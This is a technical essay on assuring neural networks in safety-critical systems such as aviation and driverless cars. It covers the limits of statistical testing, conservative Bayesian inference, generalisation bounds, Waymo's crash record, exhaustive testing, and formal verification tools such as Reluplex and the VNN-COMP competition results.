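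The per-demand figures apply to functions that rarely have to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a plant. Testers who can simulate emergencies realistically could run 3,000 of them fairly quickly. A network that controls the plant continuously would need 30 million hours of testing to demonstrate the same level, SIL 2.

People in aviation have been more sceptical. DO-178C warns developers not to treat a software level as a failure rate, and it gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available methods were not trustworthy enough. Daniels and Tudor also distrust these methods. They argue that hardware wears out at random, whereas a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those circumstances recur exactly. The usual reply is that nobody knows when such circumstances will arise, so failures in service still look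 random.

The reply seems stronger for frozen networks than for ordinary programs. One of Daniels and Tudor's counterexamples is a program that works 65,535 times and then fails when its counter wraps around to zero. A network that stores nothing between inputs cannot fail in this way. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) also defends using probabilities for networks, because engineers expect networks to make some errors and need a way to express how many.

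### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and budgets seldom allowed more than ten copies.

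Butler and Finelli then asked whether developers could save time by fixing each fault as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, successive fixes had cut one program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to 0.00077. A flight control system that reads ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, developers would reach that figure after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Running several separately written versions would not solve the problem, because developers would have to show that the versions fail independently, and they cannot test for that at such low failure rates.

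The calculation has one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls to 16 months. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because real-time systems rarely receive inputs so slowly, but some learned components might qualify. If pilots consulted the cruise-altitude adviser once an hour, a computer running its network a million times a second could simulate three billion consultations in 50 minutes. Checking the answers would take much longer, because the conventional algorithm that supplies the correct ones is slow. The result would also depend on the simulated flights that produced the inputs, and no one could show that the simulation is accurate enough to support a claim of one in a billion.

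Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have an even chance of running a billion more hours without failure, it must first run a billion hours without failure.

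They also considered whether other evidence could make up for what testing cannot show. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in each of n projects. Starting again from no opinion, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. In their analysis, combining a good development record with a long test helps, but not dramatically. Debugging also improves reliability more slowly as it goes on. In one command and control system, raising the average time to the next failure less than fourfold took almost 12 times as much total testing.

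Neither paper is about neural networks, but the basic arithmetic still applies because it depends only on how often a system fails. Claiming a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for a learned component requires evidence beyond testing.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an engineer assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing and updates those probabilities as results arrive. Few engineers can justify such a detailed starting point, and any details they invent may make the answer too optimistic. In the conservative version, they state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below this target". The method then finds the least favourable set of starting probabilities consistent with that statement.

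*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example based on human drivers in the United States, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock applied the classical rule to that rate in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe, it would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸).

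Now suppose the engineers are 90% confident before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the least favourable case, there are only two possibilities. Either the car just meets the engineers' target, with 90% probability, or it is very slightly worse than a human driver, with 10% probability. The odds start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. Each mile without a death slightly favours the safer car, and the required number of miles is

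n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million

The prior evidence reduces the test driving needed by three-quarters. The table shows how the result changes with the engineers' starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two come from the same formula.

| Confidence before testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
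| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

As the last row shows, engineers who start out 95% confident need no road test to claim 95% confidence. The saving in testing is therefore only as trustworthy as the reasons for their initial belief. In the 90% example, they might be confident because the learned parts are backed up by simple conventional safety systems, which they can verify by established methods. Much of the evidence would then be about the backup systems rather than the network.

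If the engineers' initial statement covers only a target of 100 times safer, the method cannot support a claim of 1,000 times safer, no matter how many miles are driven perfectly. Deaths also add far more to the required mileage than they do in the classical calculation. In another example, with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical calculation.

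Zhao, Banks and colleagues want to base the initial belief on work on the network itself, such as proofs that small disturbances do not change its output. They compare this with Rushby's argument about possibly perfect software. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) object in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that failures in learned models are so easy to find that perfection is unlikely in real applications. If they are right, engineers have to defend a belief in a low but non-zero failure rate. That is harder, because engineers would need to know how often similar networks with similar evidence turned out to fail that rarely, and few such records exist.

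### How learned components break the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the test inputs match those in service, that conditions stay the same, that trials are independent and that nobody changes the component. Learned components tend to violate these assumptions more easily than conventional software does.

Matching the inputs is difficult because a network may depend on details that no one thought to record. Testers can reproduce the right mix of day and night and still have too few wet runways or scratched lenses. Even a well-understood change of use can be dangerous. Daniels and Tudor point to the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

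Conditions can also change after a fair test. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours, then fails on 29 February 2020. A camera network could fail similarly when an airport installs a new kind of sign, and more hours of testing with the old signs would not have revealed the problem.

Correlation between trials makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second during 300 two-minute landings, producing 1,080,000 images, and the network makes no mistakes. If the testers treat every image as a separate trial, they get an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 360,000 images. But if a network that reads one image correctly nearly always reads the next one correctly too, the test is closer to 300 trials, and the limit is one failed landing in 100. Zhao, Banks and colleagues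 report a belief among researchers that correlation matters little when failures are absent or rare, but they want further study. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to trials that may be correlated. In its automated-driving example, failures that come one after another increase the testing needed to regain confidence.

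Retraining causes the most trouble in practice because developers usually want to improve a network when they find an error. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of test hours after any change unless the developer can justify keeping the old data, which is hard when retraining can change every weight. A test of 10,000 hours without failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours in which developers found and fixed ten faults, although both end with no known faults.

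Zhao and colleagues calculate how much a car's past driving counts as evidence of safety after an update. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim in the earlier example. If engineers are certain that version B is no worse, B needs no new miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than version A needed. B can need more miles than A because the 90% prior belief was about version A, and the engineers know only that version B is probably no worse. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city that is probably no more dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own.

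### Limits calculated from the training data

The many examples used to train a network might also serve as evidence of its safety. Learning theory offers generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data. The relevant quantity is the generalisation error, the probability that the network gives a wrong output on an input drawn from actual use. Bensalem and colleagues note that for a classifier this is the same as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

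The zero-failure rule does not apply directly to training data because training selects a network that does well on those examples. A simple bound corrects for the selection. Suppose training could have produced any of H different networks, and the one it produced makes no errors on m independent examples. A particular network with an error rate above p would pass all m with a probability of at most about e⁻ᵖᵐ. The probability that at least one of the H networks is that bad and still passes is at most H × e⁻ᵖᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives

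p ≈ (ln H + 3) / m

With one candidate, ln H is zero and the formula reduces to 3/m, the zero-failure rule. The extra term is needed when the network is chosen by its performance on the data.

For real networks, the ln H term makes the bound very loose. A network with 5,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln H is about 111,000. After a million training examples without an error, the bound is 11%. With a million weights, the bound is about 2,200%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. If developers could compress the larger network into 10 kilobytes, using a method they had chosen before seeing the data, the bound would fall to about 5.5%. If either network made no errors on a separate test set of a million examples, that would put its failure rate below 3 in a million.

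More refined bounds can be tighter than this one, but EASA acknowledges that they are still typically too loose for large networks. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that theorists still had to work with models much simpler than practical networks. For now, the theory is more useful for planning how much data to collect than for proving that a trained network is safe.

If developers try 100 networks on the same n test images and keep one that makes no errors, the formula's limit rises from 3/n to about 7.6/n. The formula does not fully cover cases like the runway-sign reader, where each new version depended on the results of earlier tests.

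### Judging cars by their record

Road vehicles are a partial exception to this pessimism. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, depend on complex learned models and can kill people, so they belong in the most difficult corner of Cofer's chart. Yet much of the public case for their safety rests on how they perform on the road.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported the company's main comparison, 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 180. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures are about 58 and 3, a 95%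 reduction.

An independent study supports the result on injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, and found 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

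There are enough injury crashes that chance cannot explain the difference. The figure for human drivers is somewhat uncertain because people do not report every crash. Waymo adjusts its injury figure for the estimated 32% of crashes that go unreported, but the gap would be wide even without the adjustment.

Cars can build up a useful safety record because the standard is lower than in aviation and the miles accumulate quickly. With human drivers, the death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 300 times the rate allowed in aviation for a single catastrophic failure condition. Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so a fleet's operator can measure their rate within months.

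The record also came after the decision to put the cars on the road. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by a separate safety case. Somebody had to approve the first few million driverless miles based on other evidence, as conservative Bayesian inference would require. The record also covers the whole service, including the remote staff who can help a car in difficulty, so it does not give a failure rate for any one network.

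### Deaths, freeways and software updates

The total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but theirs is the distance a car must drive *without a death* to match the human death rate. Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries, so it gives no separate death rate to compare.

Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have had about three fatal events over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. If Waymo's cars had none, the zero-failure rule would put their fatality rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles, a limit slightly too high to show that they are as safe as human drivers. A single death would raise that upper limit to about 1.75, or 60% above the human rate. The national rate also includes driving on freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for city taxis.

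The cars are still probably involved in fewer deaths, because fatal crashes usually resemble those that cause serious injuries, and the combined category fell by 95%. But this is an inference from related events, and it could be wrong if the software had a rare fault that caused fatal crashes without first causing a larger number of serious injuries.

Waymo's good average on city streets did not rule out a repeated fault on freeways. The company's human benchmark excludes freeways, and it began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to Sataua, three had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.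 Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective actions, but cars kept entering construction zones. Crash counts did not reveal the fault because it had not yet caused a crash.

Software updates raise the same problem over time. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult, since earlier versions drove many of the miles. Some evidence suggests that performance has not declined. Waymo (2026) also reported 82% fewer injury crashes over its first 220 million miles, through March. If the injury-crash rate had doubled over the next 50 million miles, the cumulative figure for June would have fallen to about 79%, but it did not.

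However, a running total is slow to reveal a decline in safety, and it can barely detect a change in the death rate. At the pace of early 2026, the fleet drives about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 11, so a serious decline in a new version would soon be visible. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.2 deaths over the same distance, and the new version would need 16 months without a fatal crash to reach 275 million miles. An operator that updates its software more often than that cannot establish the death rate of any single version from that version's own record.

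## Proof and exhaustive testing for simple models in critical functions

Statistical testing can put an upper bound on a component's failure rate, but it cannot demonstrate rates near those that aviation sets for level A. When a learned component has only a few bounded numerical inputs, engineers can try to rule out failures. They can test points so close together that nothing can go wrong between them, or prove mathematically that the output stays within limits for every input in a range. Cofer accepts either as a justification that a simple network has no unintended behaviour, even at level A.

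### Covering the gaps between test points

Passing every test on a grid leaves open what the network does between the grid points. To close the gaps, engineers need a limit on how steeply its output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the inputs, taking the distance between two inputs as the largest difference on any one coordinate. If neighbouring grid points lie δ apart on each input, every possible input is within δ/2 of a grid point. Its output can therefore differ from the tested output by at most

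Lδ/2

If every tested output is inside its limit by at least that margin, the outputs between the grid points are within the limit too.

Suppose a network estimates how full a fuel tank is from three sensor readings, with the readings and the estimate all scaled from 0 to 1. The estimate must be within 0.02 of the true level. If the network's output changes by at most 3 per unit of sensor change, and the true fuel level by at most 1, the error changes by at most 4 per unit, so L is 4. With grid points 0.005 apart, Lδ/2 is 0.01. If the error is no more than 0.01 at each of the 8.1 million grid points, it is no more than 0.02 anywhere. A computer running a million tests a second would finish in about eight seconds.

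Engineers can calculate a safe value for L from the weights. For each neuron in a layer, they add up the absolute values of its incoming weights, then take the largest total in the layer. They then multiply the largest totals from all the layers together. This works for ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common activation function that replaces negative sums with zero, because ReLU never makes a slope steeper.

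A toy network shows how loose the result can be. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and it computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Each of the network's two neurons has weights of 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2. The output adds the neurons with weights of 1 and 1, which also sum to 2, so the calculation gives L = 2 × 2 = 4. But y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, so it changes by at most 2 per unit change in the inputs, when one rises and the other falls.

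Overestimating the slope by a factor of two does little harm in a small network, but the overestimates multiply from layer to layer. If seven layers of weights each contribute a factor of 4, L is 16,384. To keep Lδ/2 to 0.01 with three inputs, testers would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ points, and the tests would take about 17,000 years. Calculating a separate limit for each small region of inputs works better, because many neurons output zero there and add nothing to the slope. Cofer includes this kind of gradient analysis in a list of tools for trustworthy machine learning. Measuring the slopes between neighbouring test points does not help, because the slope may be steepest somewhere between them.

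The margin causes a different problem when a network chooses between options. A collision-avoidance network may score each manoeuvre and pick the one with the lowest score. Between grid points, the lowest score can rise by Lδ/2 while another falls by the same amount, so testing confirms the choice only where the lowest score is more than Lδ below every other. Where the region for turning left meets the region for turning right, the two scores are equal, so no grid is fine enough to confirm the choice. Dense testing can still show that the network never picks a particular option in a given region, such as "no action needed" when another aircraft is close.

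### Rounding the inputs

Engineers can avoid the slope calculation by rounding each input to the nearest tested value before it reaches the network. If a sensor reads 1,037 metres and the grid has a point every 50 metres, the network receives 1,050. Because the network receives only tested inputs, the tests cover everything it can do. Cofer suggests rounding to the points in the training data, which could remove the question of generalisation for some simple systems.

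Rounding means that the network gives advice for an aircraft up to 25 metres nearer or farther away than the real one, and engineers have to show that the advice is still suitable. The output also jumps wherever the rounded value changes, so a reading that hovers around 1,025 metres could make the advice flicker between two manoeuvres. Conventional software can reduce the flicker by changing the rounded value only when the reading has moved clearly past the boundary, but this makes the rounding error slightly larger.

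A network with rounded inputs is in effect a lookup table that computes its entries on demand, but it can still be worth using because it takes up much less memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 networks that replace the table for ACAS Xu, reducing the memory needed from more than 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes. However, rounding gives up the continuous variation between table entries that, according to Katz and colleagues, can sometimes make a network better than the table.

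### A proof by hand

A proof deals with all the inputs in a range at once. Suppose engineers want to prove that the output of the toy network never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, keeps track of the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take:

1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1.
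3. The sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 2.

The resulting bound, y ≤ 2, is true but too weak. Interval arithmetic allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which is impossible because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are never both positive.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first neuron outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y ≤ 1 throughout. Dense testing with a grid spacing of 0.01 and the true slope of 2 would show only that y ≤ 1.01.

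Passing ranges of values from layer to layer is known as bound propagation. Modern tools get tighter results by using straight lines as limits instead of plain intervals. When z is between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the proof needs no cases. Unlike intervals, the lines preserve the fact that both neurons depend on the same two inputs.

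In larger networks, even straight-line limits usually leave some slack. Tools then combine them with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds for the whole range. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Search for an input that violates the property. If there is one, report it as a counterexample and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two. One option is to assume that a neuron's sum is positive in one branch and negative in the other. Another is to cut the range of an input in half.
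4. Repeat the process for each branch until the tool has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs. If engineers split both ranges of the toy network at 0.5, plain interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1 in each of the four resulting squares. The Collins technique that checks a network's error region by region uses the same idea.

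Solver-based methods write the network as a set of constraints, add the negation of the property to be proved (here, y > 1), and search for values that satisfy all of them. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) explains that any solution is a counterexample, and that if no solution exists, the property holds. These methods are complete, which means that with unlimited time they would prove or disprove any property they are given. Interval arithmetic on its own never proves a false property, but it is incomplete because it can fail to prove a true one, as it did with y ≤ 1.

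### Why proofs can take so long

Each neuron whose output could be either positive or zero may double the number of cases, so n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. They showed that any Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, can be rewritten as a question about a network. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

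In practice, tools rarely need to examine every case. Assuming that one neuron is positive narrows the possible values of others and may leave them with only one possible sign. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled the rest. The worst case is still a limitation, because engineers cannot tell from a network's size how long a proof will take. Proof times can differ greatly between two networks with the same architecture, and a proof attempt may run out of time even though the property is true.

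### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex, a tool Katz and colleagues built in 2017, made it possible to prove properties of a realistic aviation network. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. For each neuron, it stores the input sum and the output as separate values, which can be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, only after repairing that neuron five times.

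General-purpose solvers could not match Reluplex on eight simple test problems, with four hours allowed for each. Two well-known solvers completed none, two others completed two each, and a commercial optimiser completed three. Reluplex completed all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

Each of the 45 networks takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one.

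| Property, in outline | Result | Time for the completed checks |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | Held on 41 networks; four timed out | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" never scores worst in similar conditions | Violated on 35 networks; held on one | 23 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Both held on 42 networks | 11 hours |
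| "Strong right" if a nearby intruder approaches from the left | Held on one network | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | Timed out on one network | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | Violated on one network | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | Each held on one network | 83 hours |

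The completed checks took about ten days of computing time. They covered cases that earlier testing had not. Previous certification work on such systems had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faults between the simulated points.

The two properties were violated for different reasons. When vertical separation was large and the last advice was "weak left", Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. The 35 violations of the other property arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. This behavior was acceptable, so the system did not need to meet the requirement the engineers had written.

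### A missed turn and a worn part

Later studies applied proof tools to networks that companies had developed for aviation. In *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (2023), Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou, a solver-based tool, to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for good results. They found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

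The failure was at the edge of the range, where a network trained by trial and error may have had little training. Cofer then asked how to improve the training and how well it had covered the input space. Ordinary tests could have caught the failure if testers had tried that distance and direction together. The tool checked the whole range, so nobody had to think of that combination, though somebody still had to think of checking whether the aircraft turns away.

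In the same year, EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* examined how formal methods could contribute to learning assurance. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from sensor readings taken over several time steps. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals. The project linked each method to EASA's assurance objectives and checked the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity (whether the estimate always moves in the expected direction when certain readings change).

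Collins also contributed three networks of this kind to an annual verification contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The networks have 400 to 800 inputs and between 60,000 and 262,000 weights. The robustness questions allow two to 16 readings in a recorded set to vary by 5% to 40%. The monotonicity questions shift readings by 5% to 20%. A third type of question requires the estimate to be in a stated range whenever certain readings are in their own stated ranges.

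The robustness and monotonicity questions cover only the neighbourhoods of recorded readings. The network has at least 400 inputs, so those neighbourhoods are a negligible part of what it could receive. A proof that the estimate is stable around 20 recorded flights is useful evidence, but cannot replace the complete coverage possible for a network with three or five inputs. The "if-then" questions can cover more, but they get harder to answer as the ranges widen.

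Research has moved slowly from such demonstrations to operational use. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and finds persistent difficulties with large models and limited real-world validation.

### What proof tools could do in 2026

The contest, VNN-COMP, gives the best picture of what the tools can now do. Its organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. The contest grew from eight teams and 16 sets of main-track questions in 2025, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), to 11 teams and 24 sets in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track questions,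 or 94%.

| Networks | Inputs | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins remaining useful life | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700–12,300 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

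The figures are for α,β-CROWN. The ACAS Xu questions use the ten properties from 2017, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time. Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. Seven tools answered all the Collins questions. Computing time is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to proof for a network with five inputs and a few hundred neurons.

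This speed gives proof a practical advantage over statistical testing. A developer who retrains a network may have to start counting failure-free hours again. A proof also has to be repeated when the model changes, and only then, as Dolcetti and colleagues point out. But for ACAS Xu, repeating it would take at most six hours of computing, even if all 186 questions used their full allotted time.

The result for VGGNet-16 is only limited evidence that proof scales to large image networks, because the questions concern small changes to particular photographs, and some change only a single pixel. No tool proved anything about all the images a camera might take. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models, have only about one two-thousandth as many weights as VGGNet-16, but the winning tool left more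 than a third of the questions about them unsettled.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to be stable, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier of small photographs that is right on 84% of them. For 66% of the photographs, a tool could prove that the answer was right and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to two brightness levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. An engineer would be unlikely to use either network for a critical function, even with these proofs.

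AI has also begun to write the tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to create the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It settled 3,108 questions. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that learned models could also propose properties and possible counterexamples for formal tools to check. That would save engineers work, but the tools can check only whether the network has a proposed property. Engineers would still have to decide whether the aircraft needs it, as the 35 harmless violations in 2017 illustrate.

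### Properties that leave gaps

A proof covers only the stated property. The ten ACAS Xu properties concern particular situations, such as an intruder straight ahead, and six of them were checked on only one of the 45 networks. A network could satisfy all ten and still give dangerous advice in a situation none of them covers. To rule out unintended behaviour, as Cofer's approach requires, the properties together must specify which outputs are acceptable for every input in the operational design domain.

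When a network imitates a lookup table or a slow conventional algorithm, engineers can use the original as a reference and require the network's output to be close to it everywhere. They can then divide the whole input range into regions and prove the requirement in each. This leaves no gap for unintended behaviour, although any mistake in the reference carries over to the network. Without a reference, engineers can only keep adding properties to prove, with no reliable way to tell when the list is complete.

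Properties of a single network also don't establish whether the aircraft will avoid a collision. "Strong right" may be the correct output, but the outcome depends on how fast the aircraft turns, what the intruder does and what the networks output a few seconds later. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) included these effects in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* by analysing five of the ACAS Xu networks, the logic that switches between them and the motion of the aircraft. They could guarantee the safety of the aircraft in every scenario they proposed, despite uncertainty about where it started.

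That guarantee is closer to what a safety assessment needs than a statement about scores, but it is narrower because it covers only the proposed scenarios and encounters at the same altitude. A developer would probably want both kinds of proof, one to cover the whole range of inputs and the other to show that correct advice leads to safe flight.

The input range that a proof covers matters as much as the property it proves. If a proof assumes that the intruder flies at no more than 1,200 feet per second, it gives no assurance about a faster one. Conventional software can check whether each input is within the proved range, and the system needs a safe response for inputs outside it.

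### The arithmetic on the aircraft

Most proofs treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor and a flight computer may add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs.

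The tools also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these measures increase confidence in the results but that this "does not guarantee soundness". A proof from such a tool is therefore very strong evidence but not quite a mathematical proof.

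The contest organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of problems with rounding. In earlier years they had accepted counterexamples that violated a property only to within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Now a counterexample counts only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on their reference software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the software used.

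Engineers can deal with most of this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. If the fuel estimate is allowed to be wrong by up to 0.02 and rounding can shift it by at most 0.0001, they can prove a limit of 0.0199 for the exact formula. They still need to justify the limit on the rounding error, and the method fails for properties that hold with no margin. In the toy network, y reaches exactly 1, so engineers cannot prove a stricter limit than the one they need.

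Exhaustive tests can run every grid point on the flight computer itself, with its own rounding and version of the code. If the network's inputs are always rounded to the grid, the tests cover every computation that the network will perform. For the simplest networks, this may be better evidence than a proof, because it needs neither a slope limit nor a mathematical model of the network. The tests would also reveal many mistakes in the code around the network.

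Such mistakes can mean that a proof does not hold for the system that actually runs. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance written mainly for self-driving cars, Khlaaf and Ryan report that a standard code-checking tool found memory errors in the software of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Some of these errors could cause the program to load wrong but plausible weights, and a proof about the intended weights would then apply to a network that was not running. They also mention a robot that accelerated out of control because of an invalid number in its calculations. Engineers can look for these faults with the methods they already use for conventional software, and they still need to do so when they have a proof about the model.

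### Trusting the tool

Proof tools are complicated programs and have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One newcomer gave 955 such answers, mostly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Two established tools gave 94 and 58, and the winner gave one. Vibecheck, though largely the work of an AI, gave none.

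A false claim that a property holds does much more harm than a false counterexample. Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, so a false one only wastes their time. They cannot easily check a claim that a property holds, and the organisers detect a false one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

To expose such mistakes, researchers have contributed questions with known answers. One set turns logic puzzles into networks, and another hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. Other sets offer no such protection. On a set of 200 vision-transformer questions, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner could prove only 123. ACT may be better at this type of network, but a tool that approved everything would also have scored 200 out of 200, because the set's creators had removed nearly all the questions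 with known counterexamples.

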